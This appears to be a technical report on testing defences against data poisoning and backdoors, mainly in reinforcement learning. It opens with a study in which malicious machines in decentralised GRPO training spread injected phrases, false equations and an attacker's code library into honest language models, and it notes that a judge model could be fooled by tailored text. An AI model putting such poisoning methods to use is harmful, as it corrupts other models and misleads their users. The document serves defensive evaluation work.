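In decentralised training, several machines answer questions, exchange their answers as text and update their own copies of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies what happens when some of the machines are malicious, and distinguishes two kinds of poison. Out-of-context poison is unrelated to the task, such as the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of a mathematical solution. In-context poison corrupts the task itself, such as by inserting the equation 2 + 2 = 5 or a call to a code library that the attacker controls. If the final answer is still correct, the checker gives full reward, and GRPO reinforces the poison along with the rest of the answer.

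In the main experiments, one machine in four was malicious. The inserted phrase appeared in almost all the honest models' answers after about 40 rounds of training. The false equation appeared in more than half of the relevant answers after 20 rounds and levelled off at about 90%. The malicious library reached a little over 50%. A revised version of the paper adds an attack that more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the models more expensive to run.

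The strength of these attacks depends on how many answers are poisoned and whether the honest ones are correct. When one answer in twelve was poisoned, the inserted phrase rarely spread, but with three in twelve the attack succeeded every time within 20 rounds. Easy questions are a weak test of a defence, because if every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, including from the poisoned answers.

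Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. If all the machines run the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have produced every word of an incoming answer. If the models differ, a separate language model judges each answer, and any answer it rejects earns no reward. The first version of the paper gives the share of poisoned answers that each defence caught, averaged over 20 rounds.

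| Defence | Inserted phrase | False equation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability check | 100% | 21.5% |
| Judge model | 91.7% | 95.2% |

The advertised stopping rate of "up to 100%" comes from one defence against one attack. That defence missed almost four in five of the false equations, partly because a small model gives "5" a reasonable probability after "2 + 2 =". The judge did well against both attacks but slowed learning.

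According to the revised version, the defences prevent every attack except the one that lengthens answers, since a long malicious answer looks like a long honest one. Gensyn, the company where two of the researchers work, summarised the first version more cautiously in *Hail to the Thief*, acknowledging that the researchers did not get the judge to work on coding tasks.

Neither attack in the table was designed to get around the defence it faced. Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker could write text that fools the judge, but leave this to future work. This omission is serious because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the language-model defences they examined by tailoring attacks to each one.

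### Why the range is narrow

The table counts the defences and attacks in the three studies that give separate results for each.

| Study | Defences | Attacks | What the attacks corrupt | Any defence-aware attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Xu and Lai | 8 | 3 | Labels | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 | 2 | Fine-tuning examples, prompts | No |
| Blagoev and colleagues, first version | 2 | 2 | Shared answers | No |

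BIRD and SHINE, by comparison, have each been tested against seven attacks with four types of trigger, and the tests on robots trained offline corrupted every part of the log. Game researchers also share a standard attack, TrojDRL, so their results are at least roughly comparable. The three language-model studies share no attack, and nobody has run Trim-K against poisoned prompts or CROW against poisoned labels. Some of these combinations would make no sense, because Trim-K needs preference pairs and GRPO has none. But a company that trains its assistant in several stages needs to know whether its defences work together, and it can't learn this by testing one stage at a time.

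The computation needed for training is the main practical limit on how broadly defences are tested. With the settings that Guo and colleagues used for mathematics, one training run generates about 320,000 answers (8,000 questions, eight answers each, five passes through the data), and testing each new attack requires at least one more run. Researchers reduce the computation by using small models. Blagoev and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 1.5 billion weights. The main model in the study by Yang, Xu and Lai has only 384 weights, on top of a fixed network that turns text into features. Its small size is largely why they could compare so many defences.

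*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the source of the BMP-A attack, notes that flipping a preference affects the final policy less directly and less predictably than falsifying a numerical reward. Strong attacks on preference data therefore take a lot of work to design, as well as a lot of resources to run.

Computing time doesn't explain every gap, however. Yang, Xu and Lai completed their main experiments in about two hours on one computer, so they could also have tested an attack that avoids the pairs Trim-K deletes. A first test of the judge would take even less time, because a designer can check whether a poisoned answer gets past it without training a model.

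## Which attacks should a suite contain, and how many?

Few designers have the resources to run every known attack. Which attacks they choose usually matters more than how many, because ten attacks on the same weakness may reveal no more than one of them would.

### The chance of missing a flaw

If a tenth of all possible attacks would break a defence, and its designers test n attacks chosen at random, the chance that they miss the flaw is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 73% with three attacks, 35% with ten, and just under 5% with 29. If only one attack in a hundred would break the defence, they would need 299 attacks to bring the chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for this is 3 divided by the share of attacks that would succeed.

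The attacks in a real suite are not drawn at random, however. Researchers tend to publish attacks that worked on an undefended agent, and they often build them by improving earlier ones. Attacks from the same family therefore tend to succeed or fail together. If ten attacks from one family always gave the same result, they would miss the flaw 90% of the time, as one attack would. Ten attacks from five such families would miss it 59% of the time. In the walker experiment by Andam and colleagues, a defence looked strong against 600 settings of one attack, but a different attack did far more damage.

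The calculation also does not measure the risk in use, because an attacker who finds the flaw will exploit it every time, even if only one possible attack in a million works.

The formula is more useful for choosing the settings of a single attack, because designers can draw those at random. If they draw 29, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is among the strongest tenth of the settings they could have drawn.

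### Choosing different kinds of attack

A study of image classifiers shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested each defence against nine attacks that make tiny changes to training images so that a classifier learns little from them. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the average and lowest accuracy over the nine attacks for six of the defences.

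| Defence | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Attack with the lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced colour depth | 55.2% | 36.1% | AR |
| Greyscale conversion | 59.4% | 11.0% | TAP |
| Adversarial training | 71.7% | 15.0% | OPS |
| JPEG compression | 81.2% | 68.7% | NTGA |
| AVATAR | 81.3% | 66.2% | OPS |
| UEraser-Max | 88.2% | 78.0% | OPS |

Adversarial training kept accuracy between 70% and 83% under eight of the nine attacks, but the ninth, OPS, reduced it to 15%. A designer who picked three of the nine at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing OPS.

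A suite with one attack of each kind would always include OPS, because OPS is the only one of the nine attacks that changes a single pixel in each image. Of the other eight, six limit the change to any one pixel and two limit the total change to the image. Such a suite would expose the weakness of greyscale conversion, whose accuracy was only 20% under OPS. A suite consisting of EM and REM, an attack that builds on EM, would have made greyscale conversion look excellent, with an accuracy of 92% under both.

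### The coverage grid

Designers can build a grid from the five ways in which attacks on reinforcement learning differ. Four parts of the data to corrupt, three goals, three levels of knowledge and five points of entry give 180 cells, without counting differences in the fifth, the attack's budget.

The attacker's knowledge and budget don't need cells of their own. A well-informed attacker can do everything a less informed one can, so the designers only need to consider the best-informed attacker the threat model allows. They can cover budget by running each attack at several levels, up to the threat model's limit. That leaves 60 cells, defined by what the attacker corrupts, what it wants and where it gets in.

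A suite may need to divide backdoors further by type of trigger. *Plan2Cleanse*, for example, separates triggers that consist of an opponent's moves from those that change the observations. A defence that removes patches from single images could fail against an opponent's moves or a trigger spread over several images.

#### A worked example

Suppose the delivery company protects its robot with a filter that deletes any record whose reward is unusual for its street and action. The company fears an intruder who can access the server that stores the robot's records, knows how the robot learns and can alter up to 1% of the records.

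The robot's cameras sign their images and a separate tracker confirms its positions, so the intruder can falsify only rewards and actions. The simulator, the software, other robots and the finished model are outside the threat model. That leaves six of the 60 cells. The table shows a candidate attack for each, taken from earlier sections where possible.

| Corrupted part | Lower the return | Force a route | Plant a backdoor |
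|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Attack by Xu, Zeng and Singh that makes good driving look unrewarding | Smallest-change attack assumed by Banihashem and colleagues | False rewards when a natural trigger is present |
| Actions | Proxy-based corruption by Yang and colleagues | New attack needed | Q-Incept, adapted to a natural trigger |

The table omits TrojDRL, the usual test for backdoor defences, because the attack requires adding a patch to the robot's images, which this intruder cannot do. A designer who ran it would learn little about this intruder.

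The backdoor cells can be filled even though the intruder cannot put a sticker in the images, because the trigger could be something that already occurs in them, such as rain. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, call this an in-distribution trigger and consider it more dangerous than an artificial one, because the attacker doesn't have to insert a signal between the sensor and the network. They also note that falsifying the rewards alone can be enough to create some backdoors.

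Ashcraft and colleagues planted backdoors in four environments, including gridworlds with lava squares and a simulated robot. In the simplest environment, the backdoored agents reached the goal in at least 98% of normal episodes and walked into the lava in 98% of triggered ones. All four attacks adapt the same basic poisoning method, so testing a defence against all of them would cover more environments but fill few extra cells in the grid.

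None of the attacks in earlier sections forces a route by changing only the recorded actions. The designers can build such an attack or report the cell as untested, but they shouldn't fill it with another reward attack.

#### Three additions

The designers should add random corruption of rewards and actions, as a cheap check on the stronger attacks.

The suite also needs a defence-aware attack. The company's filter checks only rewards, so an intruder who knew this could make the false rewards look ordinary and do most of the damage through false actions. The attack should be able to change both the action and the reward in a record, as the intruder could. If the designers can include several defence-aware attacks, they should start with the cells in which the filter checks least.

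The last addition is a held-out attack. Ideally, someone outside the design team chooses or builds it, and the designers run it only after they have finalised the defence's settings. If they change the defence in response to the result, that attack is no longer held out and they need a new one.

A held-out attack may lie inside or outside the threat model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one with every option the learner prepared for, plus some it did not. For the delivery company, an intruder who could also falsify camera images would be unforeseen. If the filter failed against this intruder, the company's claim about rewards and actions could still be true, but a failure against a new attack on rewards would disprove that claim. Both tests are worth running, but the designers should report them separately.

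### Dropping redundant attacks

When several published attacks fit the same cell, the designers can run all of them in a small pilot and keep only those that change the worst case. The table below uses invented numbers for four attacks that falsify rewards to lower the return. Each entry is the robot's average return in one town.

| Attack (invented data) | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
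| A | 62 | **40** | 71 |
| B | 64 | 47 | 73 |
| C | **55** | 58 | **66** |
| D | 58 | 60 | 69 |

The lowest returns in the three towns are 55, 40 and 66. Attack A does more damage than B in every town, and C does more than D, so the designers can drop B and D without changing any of the three lowest returns.

If the designers had ranked the attacks by their single most damaging result, they would instead have kept A, which cuts the return to 40, and B, which cuts it to 47, and dropped C. The lowest returns would then have been 62, 40 and 71, and the robot would have looked safer in two of the towns.

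The results in *APBench* suggest that real suites contain a lot of redundancy. Four of the nine attacks produced all the lowest accuracies in the earlier table. Testing with only OPS and TAP would have given the same lowest accuracy for four of the six defences. The lowest accuracy would have been about one point higher for reduced colour depth and almost ten points higher for JPEG compression.

Running the pilot on several defences is safer than running it on one, because an attack that is redundant against a reward filter may be the most damaging against a trimmed average. A small difference, such as 71 versus 73, may be due to chance, so the designers should keep both attacks if they are unsure. They should also compare only attacks with the same goal, because an attack that forces the robot past a shop may succeed completely while barely reducing its return.

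Random corruption and the held-out attack should stay even if they never give the lowest return, because they are used to check the rest of the suite. In the worked example, the first cell now has two attacks and the other five have one each, so the three additions bring the total to ten.

### What the wider benchmarks found

The strongest attack in one setting may be weak in another. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that earlier papers had tested poisoning attacks on image classifiers under such different conditions that their results were hard to compare. They reproduced the original conditions for four attacks, then changed one condition at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step, reduced one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%.

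They then ran six attacks under standardized conditions. In transfer learning, the victim starts with a network trained on other images and trains only the last layer on the poisoned data. In the other tests, it trains the whole network from scratch. The table shows the success rates of five of the six.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, attacker knows the network | CIFAR-10, transfer, attacker doesn't know it | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
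|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | **85.0%** | 8.5% | 2.3% | **44.0%** |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | **26.0%** | 32.0% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Feature Collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10.0% | **9.5%** | 2.7% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack in the first column but almost useless in the third. The differences in the second column are small enough to be noise. A designer therefore can't pick the strongest attack from someone else's table, and needs to run a pilot in the environment where the defence will be used. The same was true in reinforcement learning, where three backdoor attacks looked equally strong in Breakout but differed greatly in Frogger.

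A published table may contain an error that changes the ranking of attacks. For transfer learning on TinyImageNet with an unknown network, the paper lists a success rate of 2.0% for Feature Collision, while the leaderboard by Schwarzschild and colleagues lists 32.0%. The other attacks score between 0.5% and 10.5%, so a score of 32.0% would put Feature Collision far ahead of them all, while 2.0% would put it well behind Bullseye Polytope. Anyone who submits an attack to the leaderboard must publish the poisoned data, which makes such discrepancies easier to resolve.

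#### Attacks that the designers did not train against

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well resistance to one test-time attack carries over to others. They trained image classifiers against an attack that can change every pixel by a limited amount, then tested them with six different attacks, including simulated fog and snow, at six strengths each.

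Their score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with that of classifiers trained against that attack, where 100 means equally good. Training against moderate changes gave a score of 72 against the attack used in training and an average of 42 against the six others. When they trained against changes eight times as large, the score against the training attack rose to 88 and the average against the others fell to 32. A designer who tested only with the training attack would have seen an improvement without noticing that resistance to the other attacks had got worse.

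Kang and colleagues also show how to choose attack strengths. For each attack, they start where a classifier trained against it begins to lose accuracy, and stop where its accuracy falls below 25% or the images would confuse a person. One classifier seemed to resist a warping attack at low strengths but failed at higher ones. For a poisoning defence, the designers could similarly start at the budget where an undefended agent begins to lose return. Kang and colleagues' final score averages over six attacks, so it can hide a complete failure against one of them.

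In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, an attacker can falsify a device's data or the model updates it sends. According to *SoK* (2025), researchers often test defences against one type of attack only with attacks of that type. The study's benchmark tests both types of defence together.

#### Easy and hard targets

The result also depends on what the attacker is trying to change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined attacks that make a classifier mislabel one particular image. They used one such attack to try to get each of 100 photographs of planes mislabelled as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and class, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

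They could partly predict how hard an image would be to attack without running an attack. They trained clean classifiers 100 times and recorded how often each image received the right label during training. For planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the images labelled correctly least often and 47% on those labelled correctly most often. The prediction was much less useful for the "dog" class when the attacker could poison 1% of the data, because almost every attack succeeded. It failed on TinyImageNet, where the attack often did worse on the images predicted to be easiest to poison.

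An earlier version, *Not All Samples Are Equal*, examined why some images are easier to poison than others. In the 2026 revision, Xu, Zhang and colleagues use the answer to argue that researchers should judge an attack on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets exaggerates its power.

That is sensible advice for comparing attacks, but a defence should be tested on the targets that are easiest to attack. If the intruder can choose any shop, the delivery company should worry about the one that is easiest to steer the robot past. Xu, Zhang and colleagues likewise advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable images first. Testing a defence only on hard targets would overstate its robustness, perhaps by a lot. If the target is fixed, such as the only bank in town, the designer should test that target however hard it is.

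### Counterparts in reinforcement learning

There appears to be no shared benchmark for poisoning defences in reinforcement learning. Designers choose their own attacks, budgets and environments, so the results of most comparisons between defences depend on the choices of whoever ran them. Two existing projects could supply parts of a benchmark.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is a collection of environments for testing robust reinforcement learning in general. It can disturb the observations, the actions, the rewards and the way the environment responds. Its easy setting adds random noise to any of these. Its hard setting uses an adversary that chooses the most harmful disturbance, but only for observations and actions. A designer could use the collection to test random corruption, but would have to add adversarial reward attacks and backdoors.

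The other project is TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted software to detect backdoors in finished models, and how the programme scored that software on models the teams could not see. These hidden tests solve the held-out problem better than any of the studies of individual defences, because the teams cannot tune their software on the test models.

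Some of the rounds used reinforcement learning. *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023) announced one in August 2023, in which agents had to cross a grid with lava. Teams at first received only one example agent. NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the leaderboard, reports in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) that the training set contained a known share of agents poisoned with a known trigger.

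TrojAI covers only part of the grid. It included defences that inspect a finished model but not those that look for poisoned data, so the delivery company could not have entered its filter. Several members of the testing teams also worked on the study by Ashcraft and colleagues, which describes similar environments and uses one basic poisoning method throughout. If the hidden agents were made with the same method, the detectors were tested on new agents but with a familiar kind of attack.

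Using a wider range of attacks would probably have mattered. Reese and colleagues report that a detection technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

Publishing a hidden test set lets more researchers use its agents, but it also lets anyone tune a detector on them. The test set from an October 2024 round with simulated robots is now available in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), and NIST has released the separate holdout set as well. A lasting benchmark would need new hidden attacks from time to time.

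### Cost and chance

Testing a defence against ten attacks at three budgets in five environments with five random seeds takes 750 training runs. The designers also need to run each attack on an undefended agent, to confirm that it works, and train both the defended and undefended agents without an attack, which brings the total to 1,550 runs. If the delivery robot takes two hours to train, all the runs would take more than four months on one computer, not counting the time needed to build the attacks.

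A shared benchmark would reduce this work. The results for undefended agents don't depend on the defence, so one group could produce them for everyone.

#### Noise in the worst result

Running fewer seeds is the easiest way to save time, but it distorts the worst-case result. Suppose the robot's true average return is 70 under every attack in the suite, and individual training runs have a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how low the worst result would be on average, purely by chance, if the results are independent and normally distributed.

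| Seeds per attack | Lowest of 10 attacks | Lowest of 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 5 | 63 | 59 |
| 20 | 67 | 64 |

The true worst case is 70 throughout. With 100 attacks and one seed each, the test would understate it by 25 points. A narrow suite tends to overstate robustness and a noisy one to understate it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A designer who runs fewer seeds per attack to make room for more attacks may replace one error with the other.

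The noise can also make a new defence look worse than an older one just because its designers tested it against more attacks. For a fair comparison, they should test both defences against the same attacks, with the same number of seeds.

Success rates measured over few trials are similarly imprecise. With N independent trials and a true success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a rate of 69%, this is about 15 percentage points for ten trials and 5 for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the original study of one attack reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. They used 100 for most of their own tests, but only 25 when training from scratch on TinyImageNet, to keep the computation manageable for other researchers.

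#### Spending runs where they matter

Running 20 seeds instead of five for every case would halve the standard error, but it would take 3,000 runs for the defended agent alone. A better option is to screen all the cases with fewer seeds and then repeat the worst ones with more.

The ten attacks at three budgets in five environments make 150 combinations, and screening each with two seeds takes 300 runs. The designers then run the three most damaging combinations in each environment with 20 new seeds each, which takes another 300. The total is 600 runs, fewer than the original 750, and the results that matter most now come from four times as many seeds.

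The new seeds are essential because averaging the screening results with the later ones would carry over the bad luck that got some combinations selected. Even with new seeds alone, a small bias remains, about 2 points in the example above, because the designers still report the lowest of three results. They can remove this bias by using the screening results to choose a single combination in each environment, but then they are more likely to choose the wrong one.

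Screening can miss the worst case, particularly if it is only slightly worse than the others, but the error is then small. Screening in a way that changes the ranking is a greater danger. Shorter training or a smaller network would save more time than removing seeds, but an attack that takes a long time to work would look harmless. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that rankings changed with the training method, which is a good reason to check a few combinations at full length before relying on a shortcut.

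Andam and colleagues recommend the average of the worst few results. This is less noisy than the minimum, but it understates the damage an attacker can do with the single most effective attack, so it works best alongside the worst case.

Designers can also remove some of the noise without extra runs by reusing the same random choices. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed their random choices of images in advance, so that every attack was tested on the same targets. In reinforcement learning, designers could test each defence with the same seeds, starting states and targets. Luck would then account for less of the difference between defences, although training runs with the same seed can still diverge quickly.

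### What a report should show

The full table should give the result for every attack, budget and environment, along with the number of seeds and how much the results vary between them. It should also include results for the undefended agent and results without an attack. Other researchers can then calculate whichever summary they need and see whether an attack was too weak to test the defence.

A worst-case result is useful only to readers who face the same attacker, so the report should give one for each threat model. The delivery company could report the lowest return under attacks that change only rewards, and another under attacks that change rewards, actions or both. The second figure could be much lower, but a customer whose robot stores its actions securely would need only the first.

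Budget curves should show the number of corrupted records as well as their share. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed without a consistent pattern, and two attacks swapped places in the ranking. A claim that a defence withstands "1% poisoning" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the size of the log.

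Finally, the report should list the untested cells and the reason for each omission. The threat model may exclude the attack, nobody may have built it, or it may take too long to run. Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported that they left out Convex Polytope because each attack took more than an hour, compared with 40 and 100 seconds for two of the others. The delivery company could say just as precisely that its threat model excluded attacks on camera images, and that it had no attack that forces a route by altering recorded actions alone. A customer would then know that the intruder in the company's threat model could exploit the second gap.
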